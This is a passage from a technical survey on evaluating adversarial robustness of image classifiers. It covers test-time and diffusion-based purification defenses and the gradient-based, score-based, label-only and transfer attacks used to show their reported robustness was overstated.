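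They measured 51.02% robust accuracy against a one-step gradient attack and 51.42% against PGD with 20 steps, both computed on the network without the purifier. A one-step attack that does as well as an iterative one is among the warning signs on Athalye and colleagues' list. Shi and colleagues also tried an attacker who knows about the defense. This attacker maximizes

$$L_{\text{cls}}(x,y)-\beta\,L_{\text{aux}}(x),$$

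the classification loss minus a multiple β of the disagreement, and so looks for images that fool the classifier but leave the purifier nothing to correct. This didn't lower accuracy, and they concluded that knowing the defense gives an attacker no advantage. However, both terms in the formula use the image before purification, so the search gets no information about what the purifier does to it.

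Croce and colleagues ran the purifier at every attack step. Instead of taking the base model's gradient only at the final purified image, they averaged it over the images $x_1,\dots,x_T$ that the purifier passes through on the way:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_u L(f(u),y)\,\big|_{u=x_t}.$$

The attack tries to push every intermediate image toward a wrong label, so that the purifier has no safe point along its path to return to. With 1,000 iterations, robust accuracy fell to 3.7%. The evaluators had first confirmed that they were running the defense correctly by repeating the one-step transfer test, which gave 54.5%, close to the published figure. They don't report results using the final image's gradient alone, so it is unknown how much of the drop comes from averaging.

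### ADP: a converged attack with the wrong gradient

ADP, from *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models* (Yoon, Hwang and Lee, 2021), uses a score network, which learns to remove noise from images and outputs the direction from a noisy image toward a more typical one. ADP adds random noise to the incoming image, then takes up to ten small steps in that direction. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, about eight times the attacker's budget, and is meant to mask the perturbation. ADP repeats the process ten times with fresh noise and averages the class probabilities.

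Their evaluation was more thorough than most. Against an attacker who ignores the purifier, accuracy was 80.24%. Identity BPDA with 15 noise samples per step lowered it to 70.01% after 40 steps and 69.71% after 100. More steps can't correct a bad approximation of the gradient, because every step repeats the same error. An evaluator could easily mistake the small drop between 40 and 100 steps for a sign that no attack would do much better.

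One result in the paper pointed to the problem. Without the added noise, the defense kept 76.87% accuracy under BPDA but only 47.6% under a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs. Yoon and colleagues treated this as a weakness of the noise-free version, because accuracy under the black-box attack was 80.80% with noise. More likely, the identity was a poor stand-in for the purifier in both versions, and noise disrupted the black-box estimates, which depend on small differences between outputs.

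The loop is differentiable, so Croce and colleagues could use its true gradients. They took 10 APGD steps with 200 noise samples each and measured 33.7%. That is 2,000 noisy copies per image, compared with 1,500 in the original 100-step attack, so the number of copies alone doesn't explain the drop. But they changed both the gradient and the number of samples per step, so their result doesn't show how much each contributed.

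Under attack, ADP was still far more accurate than its base model, which scored 0%. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network is more accurate than ADP, at 44.04%, and needs one forward pass per image.

### CLC-NN: holding the corrections fixed

Chen, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-loop Control*, treat a network's layers as time steps in a process that a controller can steer. Before deployment, they record each layer's activations on clean images and find the few directions that account for most of the variation. A perturbed image tends to move the activations away from those directions, and more so with each layer. At inference, the defense adds a correction to every layer's activations and uses gradient descent to adjust all the corrections so that the activations move back toward those directions. The optimization can also penalize large corrections.

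On a normally trained network, Chen and colleagues reported 50% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 2/255, 31% at 4/255 and 11% at 8/255. At 8/255 they also reported 76% accuracy against an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation. Accuracy is probably higher against this attack because its perturbations end just across the decision boundary.

Croce and colleagues examined the strongest PGD result, which was at 2/255. The trained models weren't public and some settings were undocumented, so they trained their own network and searched for settings that came close to the published numbers. With the original attack, they measured 34.5%. The table lists this as the "reported" figure, but the original paper claimed 50%.

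According to Croce and colleagues, the designers had called adaptive attacks infeasible for two reasons. The attacker would have to steer all the corrections to zero, and the gradient of the optimization would be too difficult to compute. But the defense can fail while the corrections are not zero, and an attacker can approximate the gradient. Croce and colleagues ran the defense on the current image, held the resulting corrections $u^*$ fixed as if they were constants, and took the gradient through the final forward pass only:

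$$\nabla_x L\big(f(x;u^*),y\big), \qquad u^* \text{ held constant}.$$

This is BPDA for a defense that changes the network instead of the image. It leaves out how the corrections change with the image. Even so, 20 steps of PGD with this gradient lowered accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%, and 100 steps of APGD lowered it to 5.6%.

### The anti-adversary layer: the same decisions with more confidence

*Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2021) proposes a defense that reverses the direction of an ordinary attack. The defense takes the base model's label and changes the image in two gradient steps to make the model more confident in that label, even if an attack has already made the label wrong.

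The defended classifier therefore gives the same label as the base model on every image, apart from rare numerical errors. The two have the same decision boundary, adversarial examples and true robust accuracy, as in the one-dimensional example in the previous section.

Attacks fail for numerical reasons, because high confidence makes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanish and leaves almost no change in the output scores between attempts for score-based attacks to use. The 79.2% in the table came from a range of such attacks. Alfarra and colleagues had tried an attack that uses only the predicted label, but it left both the defended and the base model at 86.0% accuracy, close to the 88.0% on clean images, which suggests it barely worked. Croce and colleagues used RayS, a more efficient attack of this type, with 10,000 queries per image, and accuracy fell to 66.6% both with and without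 the defense. Perturbations they computed on the base model were stronger still and left both models at 63.7%.

Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks matter for the worst case, but argue that the worst case may matter little in deployment because commercial services hide the inner workings of their models. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that one black-box attack needs more queries against their classifier than against the base model. However, that attack relies on the loss, and therefore on the model's scores. RayS, which needs no more access than a user of a commercial service has, worked at least as well against the defended model as against the undefended one. The defense hinders only attackers who rely on scores or on its gradients.

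### Clean images in transfer tests

Three of the other evaluations had a simpler fault. Attacking a long optimization loop takes a lot of compute, so designers often ran AutoAttack on the base model, saved the images it returned and classified them with the defense switched on. By default, AutoAttack's code returns a perturbed image only if the attack succeeded. If the attack failed, or the base model had already misclassified the image, the code returns the original. This is harmless for measuring the base model's own robust accuracy, but not for testing another model on the same images.

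Suppose a base model classifies 850 of 1,000 clean images correctly and AutoAttack then fools it on 310 of those. The code returns 310 perturbed images and 690 untouched ones, including the 540 that the base model still classified correctly under attack. A designer who runs the defended model on this set is testing it mostly on clean images. If the defense corrects 70 of the 310 and leaves every other answer alone, the apparent robust accuracy rises from 54% to 61%, although the defended model was never tested on perturbed versions of the 540.

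SODEF's results are close to this example. Its base model had 53.9% robust accuracy, and the defended model had 60.9% accuracy on AutoAttack images generated against the base model. When Croce and colleagues instead used the highest-loss perturbation for each image, whether or not it had fooled the base model, the defended model's accuracy was 52.2%. AutoAttack also stops working on an image as soon as the predicted label changes, so even its successful perturbations may be too weak to transfer well.

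AutoAttack contains strong versions of PGD, yet plain PGD was often more effective in the original evaluation of HD, which was a sign that something was wrong. The contrastive purifier's original evaluation gave 67.79% accuracy under AutoAttack and 64.64% under PGD. Croce and colleagues got nearly the same AutoAttack figure, 67.0%, but 63.9% when they transferred properly perturbed images.

Even after the transfer test was fixed, HD appeared to improve one base model from 63.0% to 65.9%. Croce and colleagues then computed perturbations on a shortened version of HD, with 5 optimization steps instead of 20, and applied them to the full version. Taking the worse result of the two attacks for each image lowered HD to 61.0%, below the base model. The contrastive purifier similarly fell to 58.4% once the attack included the defense, using BPDA and 16 EOT samples.

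### Robust and non-robust base models

The result depends largely on how robust the base model already was. The base models of CLC-NN, SOAP and ADP had 0.0% accuracy under attack. ATLD+ also had a weak base model, although its designers thought it was robust. That model had 65.40% accuracy against a 100-step attack, but only 7.7% when Croce and colleagues used more suitable losses and many restarts. All four defenses added some robustness, but they reached only 3.7% to 33.7% accuracy under attack, and the CLC-NN figure was measured at a quarter of the usual perturbation budget. Adversarial training does much better with a small fraction of the computation at inference.

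The other five defenses had adversarially trained base models. The anti-adversary layer left the base model's robust accuracy unchanged, and SODEF, HD, AID-purifier and the contrastive purifier lowered it. The evidence for a drop is stronger for some of these four than for others, since one percentage point on 1,000 images is only ten images.

- AID-purifier lost more than five points on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, it fell from 23.3% to 18.2%.
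- SODEF lost one to two points under both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ2 budget, and did so again with the larger base model on the RobustBench leaderboard.
- HD lost two points on one base model and was level with two others.
- The contrastive purifier lost a single point, in a test with batches of 50 images instead of 512, which may have weakened it. When Croce and colleagues hid the comparison images from the attacker, it still didn't beat its base model.

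The safer conclusion, then, is that HD and the contrastive purifier add nothing. AID-purifier had the only apparent success on a trained base model, raising robust accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, from 10.5% to 29.1% at a budget of 12/255. A longer attack cut this to 25.0%, and the base model was unusually weak for an adversarially trained one. Croce and colleagues note that standard adversarial training can exceed 40% in this setting.

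### Iterative defenses since 2022

Croce and colleagues called their results disappointing but did not think the results challenged the whole idea of adapting at inference. They still expected that such defenses could bring significant gains, and asked designers to weigh any gain against the computation it requires. They also hoped that the defender's extra work might force the attacker to do even more.

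*Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (2024) treats the time needed to break its purifier as part of the defense. Its denoising process takes 100 steps. But an attacker has to attack only the images they want to alter, while the defender has to purify every image that arrives, including the harmless ones. Attacks also become easier to run. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) computes exact gradients through the whole run of a randomized purifier, using memory that doesn't grow with the number of purification steps. Lack of memory is therefore no longer a reason to use BPDA instead of the full gradient.

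Designers of later defenses know the 2022 results. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) states that most iterative defenses are not competitive with models that stay fixed at inference. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) tests its defense with AutoAttack and with transfer attacks that target the defense's reliance on the base model's first prediction. It counts an image as broken if any of these attacks succeeds.

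Designers still build purifiers that optimize each image. *PurSAMERE* (2026) uses a score network, as ADP did, and moves each image to a nearby point with low expected reconstruction error.

Much of the recent work protects CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions and has almost no robustness of its own. Most of the results come from attacks that the defenses' designers built. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) pairs its defense with a detector, and its adaptive attack raises the classification loss while penalizing images that trigger the detector. With a penalty weight of 0.1, robust accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, fell from 39.6% to 27.2%, compared with 0.3% for the undefended model. With a weight of 1, it was 34.7%, because the larger penalty pulled the optimization away from fooling the classifier. Trying more weights might push accuracy below 27.2%. The attack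 on SOAP had the same form and the same difficulty.

*Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) reports strong robustness against BPDA with EOT on Caltech101, a set of object photographs. But about 81% of the attack's images exceeded the defense's detection threshold. An attacker who knows the threshold would try to stay under it, as in the previous example, so this attack probably left part of the defense untested.

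Designers of rival defenses provide some outside checks. *ATAC* (2025), another CLIP defense, includes adaptive attacks on itself and on an earlier defense, TTC. One of these attacks is designed to trigger the correction and then exploit it, using EOT to optimize through the whole pipeline. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* re-evaluates purifiers that use diffusion models, the largest later family, which needs separate treatment.

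Some designers now limit their claims instead. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) presents SAFER, a method for models that keep adjusting themselves to incoming images. The main tests use perturbations computed in advance on an independent model, without using gradients through the deployed model. The paper claims robustness only in that black-box setting and calls an attacker who fully adapts to the defense an open challenge.

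## How do gradient-free and transfer attacks expose hidden gradients?

A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack by ignoring the model's parameters, so the best white-box attack on a classifier is at least as strong as the best black-box attack. If a black-box attack beats PGD, then PGD has missed adversarial examples. Misleading gradients are the usual reason, though a badly chosen loss can have the same effect.

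Carlini and colleagues advise comparing attacks image by image as well as on average. Suppose PGD fools a classifier on 400 of 1,000 images and a black-box attack fools it on 350. PGD has the higher success rate, as a white-box attack should. But if PGD failed on 100 of those 350, the classifier is wrong on at least 500 images, and its robust accuracy is at most 50%, not the 60% measured with PGD alone.

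Adversarial training does well in this comparison. Uesato and colleagues measured 47% robust accuracy under PGD and 51% under a gradient-free attack. Only 0.2% of images were misclassified under the gradient-free attack but not under PGD.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

Their gradient-free attack was SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), an optimization method from 1992. It needs the classifier's score for each class but no derivatives. Let $J(x)$ be the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes, so that $J$ is negative when the classifier is wrong. The attacker draws $n$ random patterns $v_1,\dots,v_n$, in which every pixel value gets +1 or −1 with equal probability, and computes

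$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{J(x+\delta v_i)-J(x-\delta v_i)}{2\delta}\,v_i.$$

They then move the image a small step in the direction that lowers $J$, clip it to the budget and repeat.

For a small $\delta$, the fraction is roughly the sum of the derivatives for all pixel values, each multiplied by its random sign. Multiplying this sum by the random sign for one pixel value leaves the derivative for that value, plus other terms that keep random signs and average out to zero. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,071 other terms, so $n$ has to be large.

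An ordinary gradient describes an infinitely small neighborhood of the image, but SPSA measures changes over a distance $\delta$ that the attacker chooses, so it can work where the derivative is zero or meaningless. For example, JPEG compression rounds away fine detail and has no useful gradient. As a defense on ImageNet at a budget of 2/255, it had 15% accuracy against perturbations computed on the base model. Uesato and colleagues lowered this to 0% by running SPSA on the compression and the classifier together. SPSA also broke PixelDefend, whose long optimization loop makes gradients vanish.

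The disadvantage is that each step takes $2n$ evaluations of the classifier. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), which uses unlabeled images in adversarial training, ran SPSA for 40 steps with a batch size of 8,192. This took about 330,000 evaluations per image, or twice as many if the batch size counts patterns rather than evaluations. As expected, the classifier's accuracy was higher under SPSA (64.9%) than under PGD (61.1%).

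### Random search on the scores

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, avoid estimating gradients altogether. For an ℓ∞ budget, their attacker

1. adds vertical stripes one pixel wide to the image, each shifting every color channel by +ε or −ε at random;
2. picks a square at a random position and resets the perturbation inside it to +ε or −ε, chosen at random for each color channel;
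3. clips the image to the valid range and queries the classifier once;
4. keeps the change if $J$ fell, and otherwise undoes it;
5. stops if the label is now wrong, and otherwise returns to step 2, using smaller squares as the search goes on.

Each round uses one query, and the usual limit is 10,000 queries per image. On three normally trained ImageNet classifiers, with perturbations of up to 0.05 (about 13/255), successful attacks needed 31 to 197 queries on average. The attack failed on at most 0.3% of images.

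Andriushchenko and colleagues found a clear case of gradient masking in MNIST networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. Under an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, the networks' robust accuracy was 69.2% after one run of PGD and 36.0% after 100 random restarts, but only 2.4% after a single run of Square Attack. SignHunter, another black-box attack, left accuracy at 94.9% on the same test because it searched only a small part of the allowed region. An evaluator who used SignHunter as the only gradient-free check would have seen no problem with PGD.

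### Searching with the label alone

Attacks that use scores can fail when a defense flattens the scores, as the anti-adversary layer does. Hard-label attacks use only the predicted label. In the one-dimensional example from the adaptive attacks section, enough rounds of purification give an input of 0.5 and its neighbors a score of exactly 1, so SPSA with a small $\delta$ measures a difference of zero. But an attacker who sees only the label can try $x=-1$, which is 1.5 away, and see the label change. Bisecting that interval five times shows that the boundary lies between 0.469 and 0.516 from the starting point. This takes six queries in total, however many rounds the purifier runs.

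Real images have thousands of values, so the attacker also has to choose a direction. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) considers only directions that change every value by the same amount, up or down, because strong ℓ∞ perturbations mostly have this form. The search starts with all values going up. It then flips the sign of the change for the whole image, each half, each quarter and so on, and keeps a flip if it brings the boundary closer. To save queries, the attacker first tests each new direction at the shortest distance found so far and discards it if the label is still correct there.

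Chen and Gu tested five classifiers built with various forms of adversarial training. The table gives their accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 0.031, with up to 40,000 queries for RayS.

| Training method | PGD, cross-entropy loss | PGD, margin loss | Square Attack | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 50.6% | 51.5% | 52.7% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 56.3% | 55.3% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
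| Sensible adversarial training | 60.1% | 57.9% | 58.2% | 42.5% |
| Feature scattering | 70.4% | 54.8% | 55.3% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 75.3% | 68.9% | 69.0% | 46.9% |

RayS was the weakest attack on the first two classifiers, as expected, since it had the least information. On the other three it was the strongest by at least ten points, and these classifiers, which had seemed better, were less robust than those trained with standard adversarial training.

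PGD and Square Attack, both using the margin loss $J$ defined above, give results within about a point of each other in every row. Chen and Gu conclude that the results depend heavily on the loss, because a loss can be a poor guide to how close an image is to being misclassified. RayS measures the distance to the decision boundary directly. When a black-box attack does better than a gradient-based one, an evaluator should therefore try a different loss as well as a different gradient.

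### Transferring perturbations

A transfer attack computes the perturbation on another model, the surrogate, so it doesn't need the defense's gradients. For a test-time defense, the obvious surrogate is the base model, and Croce and colleagues suggest adding other public models from RobustBench. A white-box attack on the full defense should do better than a transfer attack, so if it does worse, the white-box attack is faulty.

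A failed transfer attack proves much less. A denoising network that won a defense competition kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet against perturbations computed on its base model. The network is differentiable, so Uesato and colleagues ran PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together, and accuracy fell to 0%.

As the SODEF results showed, a transfer test needs the highest-loss perturbation for every image, including images on which the attack did not fool the base model. Suppose the defense shifts the base model's margin $J$ by up to 1 in either direction, depending on the image. A perturbation that lowers the base model's margin to −0.1 may fail after the shift, but one that lowers it to −3 will still work. A perturbation that lowers the margin only to +0.1 does not fool the base model, but it may well fool the defended one.

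The best surrogate can be the defense itself without the part that makes its gradient unreliable. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) examined a defense that classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions from several layers by rescaling the scores twice and taking the third-highest score for each class. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the defense kept 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 54.0% under PGD with 500 steps.

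When Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a simple average, robust accuracy fell. CrossMax could have been making the classifier more robust, or only masking the gradient. They computed perturbations on the averaging version and applied them to the original defense. Accuracy fell to 32.6%, lower than under direct PGD, so masking was at least part of the explanation. Averaging over the defense's randomness lowered it to 27.5%, and more steps, more samples and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%. These figures come from only 100 test images, but the drop is far larger than the variation of two or three points between runs.

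### Warning signs in the results

A longer checklist by Carlini and colleagues restates Athalye and colleagues' symptoms of obfuscated gradients as comparisons to run. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports five of these comparisons for its own defense, and its figures show what normal results look like.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious | Figures for a defense without the sign |
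|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | Following the gradient further should help | 76.81% accuracy after 1 step, 44.83% after 40 |
| A transfer attack beats the white-box attack | The attacker with less information should do worse | 70.13% under transfer, 44.83% under white-box PGD |
| An attack with no limit on the perturbation sometimes fails | The attacker can turn any image into any other | 0% accuracy |
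| Random noise works where the attack failed | The attack is missing examples that guessing can find | No success in 100,000 draws per image |
| A larger budget doesn't lower accuracy | It includes every perturbation in the smaller budget | 44.83%, 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12% at 8, 16, 32 and 64/255 |

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) says that more steps should increase an attack's success, whereas Carlini and colleagues say that doubling the steps should make no difference. Both are right at different stages, because success should rise over the first steps and then level off. If it is still rising when the attack stops, the attack needs more steps. If extra steps never help, the gradient may not point in a useful direction.

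The defense passed all five comparisons in the table, but PGD still overestimated its robustness. AutoAttack lowered its accuracy to 39.43%, about five points below the PGD figure. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient. They expect some useless defenses to pass every item, and note that adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses, fails at least one.

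### Testing the attack on a planted adversarial example

All these checks compare attacks with one another, so they can miss a fault that the attacks share. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, instead test an attack on a problem that they know has a solution. For each test image, the evaluator

1. samples many points well inside the perturbation budget and at least one on its edge;
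2. runs them through the defended network, leaving everything except the last layer unchanged;
3. trains a new last layer to give the inner points one label and the edge points another, and skips the image if the two groups can't be separated perfectly;
4. runs the original attack on this two-label classifier.

The edge points are adversarial examples by construction, so a sufficiently strong attack should find one. Zimmermann and colleagues required an attack to succeed on 95% of images to pass. They applied the test to thirteen published defenses, all of which stronger attacks had already broken or later broke, and eleven of the original evaluations failed. One attack found the planted example only 4% of the time, and its code let the network's normalization statistics change during the attack. With those statistics held constant and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack scored 100%, and the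 defense's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the code worked but pushed images away from the label the classifier predicted instead of the true label, so it corrected the mistake on some misclassified images. The test can't catch this because its new classifier starts out right on every image. In the other, the planted problem was so easy that random guessing solved it more than 75% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore recommend always reporting the success rate of random guessing too.

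An attack that passes the test can find adversarial examples in a modified network. A reliable attack must be able to do this, but passing doesn't prove that it finds all the adversarial examples in the real network. If the attack fails, the defense may still be strong, but its evaluation gives no reason to trust it. The original attack on the CrossMax defense passed on only 60% of images.

### Randomness and query cost

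Randomized defenses weaken the gradient-free checks. If a defense draws fresh noise for every query, the two scores that SPSA compares differ even when its perturbation has no effect. Square Attack may keep a useless change because the noise happened to favor it, and a binary search goes wrong where the label varies between queries. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that gradient-free attacks fail most often because the model is randomized. An evaluator can average over several queries, which takes proportionally more of them, or remove the randomness by fixing the seed at each attack step, as Croce and colleagues suggest.

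Query-based attacks take the most computation on the defenses that most need checking. ADP takes 176 times as long to run as its base model, so 10,000 queries on one image take as long as 1.76 million classifications by the base model. Averaging ten draws per query would raise this to 17.6 million. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that, because attacking PixelDefend takes so much computation, they don't know whether a longer search would find more adversarial examples.

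Errors in attack code can also make a defense look worse than it is. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' study overstated the damage because their code measured the budget at each stage from the previous stage's output, which allowed perturbations ten times too large. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's designers, found the mistake. In the corrected attack, Zhang and colleagues save the final images and use a separate script to evaluate them against the original data and defense.

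## Does cleaning an image with a diffusion model make a classifier robust?

A purifier needs information about what natural images look like. Designers usually get it from a generative model, a network that learns to produce new images resembling its training data. Each advance in image generation has therefore led to new purifiers.

### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

Later purifiers followed the pattern of two from 2018, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN. PixelDefend uses a model that estimates how probable each pixel value is, given the pixels before it. The defense goes through the image in order and changes each value to the most probable one within a small range of the original. Defense-GAN uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator turns a list of random numbers, the latent code, into an image. The defense searches for the code whose image is closest to the input and passes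 that image to the classifier. The attacker's changes should disappear, because the generator has learned to produce only natural images.

Neither defense kept its reported robustness. Uesato and colleagues cut PixelDefend to below 10% accuracy, and Athalye and colleagues partly broke Defense-GAN. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, report 9% accuracy for PixelDefend on CIFAR-10 under BPDA with EOT at 8/255. They also tested the idea behind Defense-GAN with StyleGAN2, a much stronger generator, on a classifier that detected eyeglasses in celebrity portraits, with an attack budget of 16/255. Under BPDA with EOT, accuracy was 10.80% when they found the latent code by optimization. It was 75.00% when a separate network computed the code, though BPDA often overstates the robustness of purifiers.

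Nie and colleagues blame the quality of the older models, since GANs often fail to produce some kinds of images at all. Even with a better generator, an attacker can try to steer the purifier toward a convincing image of the wrong class, because the model can generate every class.

### How DiffPure works

Diffusion models had overtaken GANs in image quality by 2021. They generate an image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. ADP, one of the nine iterative defenses, already used a related network to clean images, but Nie and colleagues were the first to use both halves of a diffusion model, the process that adds noise and the one that removes it. They call the defense DiffPure. Time $t$ runs from 0, a clean image, to 1, pure noise, and the defense

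1. adds noise to the incoming image $x_a$, as much as the diffusion model would have added by a chosen time $t^*$;
2. runs the denoising process from $t^*$ back to 0;
3. gives the result to an ordinary classifier.

The first step is a single formula,

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,z,$$

where $z$ is random Gaussian noise and $\alpha$ falls from 1 toward 0 as $t$ grows. The second step solves the equation

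$$d\hat{x} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\left[\hat{x} + 2\,s_\theta(\hat{x},t)\right]dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\,d\bar{w}$$

with small negative time steps $dt$. Here $\beta(t)$ is the rate at which the model adds noise at time $t$, and $s_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the direction toward more probable images. The last term adds a little fresh noise at every step, so the same input gives a different purified image each time.

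For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues chose $t^*=0.1$, equivalent to 100 of 1,000 steps. With the usual noise schedule, $\alpha$ is about 0.90, so the image has a weight of 0.95 and the noise a weight of 0.32. Diffusion models use pixel values between −1 and 1, so a perturbation of 8/255 changes a value by at most 0.063. The noise is therefore about five times as large as the attacker's largest change, but large shapes and colors stay visible.

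The choice of $t^*$ is a trade-off, because more noise hides the perturbation better but also hides what the picture shows. At $t^*=0.075$, DiffPure had 91.03% accuracy on clean images and 77.43% under BPDA with EOT. At $t^*=0.1$ it had 89.02% and 81.40%. Nie and colleagues support this with two theorems. According to the first, the distributions of noised clean images and noised adversarial images get steadily closer as $t$ grows. The second limits how far the purified image can end up from the clean original $x$, with high probability:

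$$\|\hat{x}(0)-x\| \le \|\delta\| + C\sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1} + C_s\,\gamma(t^*).$$

$\gamma(t^*)$ is half the integral of $\beta$ from 0 to $t^*$, so the limit rises with $t^*$. $C$ depends mainly on the number of pixel values, and $C_s$ on how large the network's output can get. The theorem does not prove that the purifier removes anything, because the limit is never smaller than the perturbation. For a CIFAR-10 image at $t^*=0.1$, the second term alone is more than 26, while a perturbation of 8/255 adds at most 3.5.

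Nie and colleagues measured 70.64% robust accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images, using AutoAttack at 8/255 with 20 EOT samples. The classifier was trained normally and had no robustness of its own. The result was about five points higher than that of the best network of the same size adversarially trained without extra data.

DiffPure's larger attraction was its protection against attacks not used in training. An adversarially trained network had 49.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255, 19.2% under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 1, and 4.8% under StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their colors. DiffPure, using the same architecture for its base model, had 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% under the same three attacks. Some certified defenses also add noise and remove it with a diffusion model, but DiffPure has no certificate, so the evidence for its robustness depends on the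 strength of the attacks used to test it.

Those attacks needed a gradient through a very long computation. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which treats the denoising process as a continuous curve and finds the gradient by solving a second equation backward along it. The method doesn't store intermediate results, so memory use stays constant however many steps the defense takes. They acknowledge that the result is close to the true gradient only if the numerical error is small.

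### Better gradients

DiffPure cleans an image in a finite number of steps, but the adjoint method computes the gradient of the continuous process that those steps approximate. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, by Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim, tests how much this difference matters. Under a PGD and EOT attack at 8/255, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% when the attack used adjoint gradients and 46.84% when it used surrogate gradients, which are computed through a version of the defense with fewer steps.

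The researchers couldn't compute DiffPure's exact gradient because the full loop needed too much memory, but they could for SODEF, a defense that solves a differential equation. Under AutoAttack, SODEF had 57.76% accuracy with adjoint gradients and 49.28% with exact ones. Its base model had 53.69%, so SODEF reduced robustness even though the adjoint gradients had made it appear to help.

Measured accuracy also depended on the attack. With the same surrogate gradients, DiffPure had 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack but 46.84% under PGD with EOT. For ADP, the figures were 59.53% and 33.48%, and the second is almost exactly what Croce and colleagues measured with their own attack. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, DiffPure's accuracy differed by only about two points between the two attacks. One likely reason AutoAttack was weaker is that it stops at the first label change. With a randomized defense, that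 change may come from a single random draw, and the next draw may reverse it.

Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, took a different approach to the long loop. To keep the gradient from vanishing on its way through thousands of network layers, they added a second objective that acts inside the loop. Let $x_t$ be the image at time $t$ while the defense adds noise, and $x'_t$ the image at the same noise level while it removes noise. The attacker tries to increase

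$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\,w(t)\;d(x_t, x'_t)\,\big],$$

the distance $d$ between the two, weighted by $w(t)$ and averaged over many times $t$. If the denoising process drifts away from the path it should retrace, the final image will be a poor reconstruction. The attack on SOAP by Croce and colleagues also used intermediate images, but it needed the classifier to judge them, and a classifier trained on clean images gives little guidance on noisy ones.

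Kang and colleagues also showed how to differentiate through the whole of a diffusion purifier in limited memory. The attacker

1. runs the purifier once and stores only the image after each step;
2. repeats the last step from its stored input, this time keeping everything needed for the gradient;
3. computes the gradient for that step, then frees the memory;
4. does the same for each earlier step, back to the original image.

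Robust accuracy under this attack was more than 20 percentage points lower than under earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and more than 10 points lower on ImageNet at 4/255.

Xiao Li, Wenxuan Sun and colleagues, who designed *ADBM*, then combined exact gradients with a long PGD attack and many EOT samples. The table compares attacks on DiffPure, all on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with each finished adversarial image purified once.

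| Attack on DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT | 81.40% |
| AutoAttack with adjoint gradients | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim's attack with surrogate gradients | 51.13% |
| PGD with exact gradients, 200 steps, 20 EOT samples | 45.83% |
| The same with 40 EOT samples | 45.64% |
| The same with 400 steps and 20 EOT samples | 46.16% |

The last three figures agree within the random variation between runs, which is about one point. DiffPure's robust accuracy against this attacker is therefore probably close to 45%, although a different kind of attack might lower it. Li and colleagues' own purifier uses a diffusion model trained to map noised adversarial images directly to clean ones, and in their tests it improved on DiffPure by 4.4 points on average.

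They also found that most of DiffPure's computation adds little robustness. DDIM, a way of running a diffusion model without adding fresh noise during denoising, works with very few steps. Reducing the number of denoising steps from 100 to one lowered accuracy on clean images from 93.50% to 91.80% and left robust accuracy almost unchanged, at 41.21% with 100 steps and 41.41% with one.

### One purification or many

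Each of these evaluations purified the finished adversarial image once and checked the label. A real attacker may be able to submit the same image again and have it purified with new random noise. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that a single check understates this risk, and Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, call single-check evaluation statistically invalid.

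Suppose the classifier mislabels an adversarial image in 10% of purifications. The defense will pass a single check 90% of the time. An attacker who can submit the image ten times will get at least one wrong label with probability $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. If the defender purifies the image ten times and takes the majority label, that label will almost never be wrong. The measured robustness therefore depends on how many attempts the attacker gets and whether the defender takes a majority vote.

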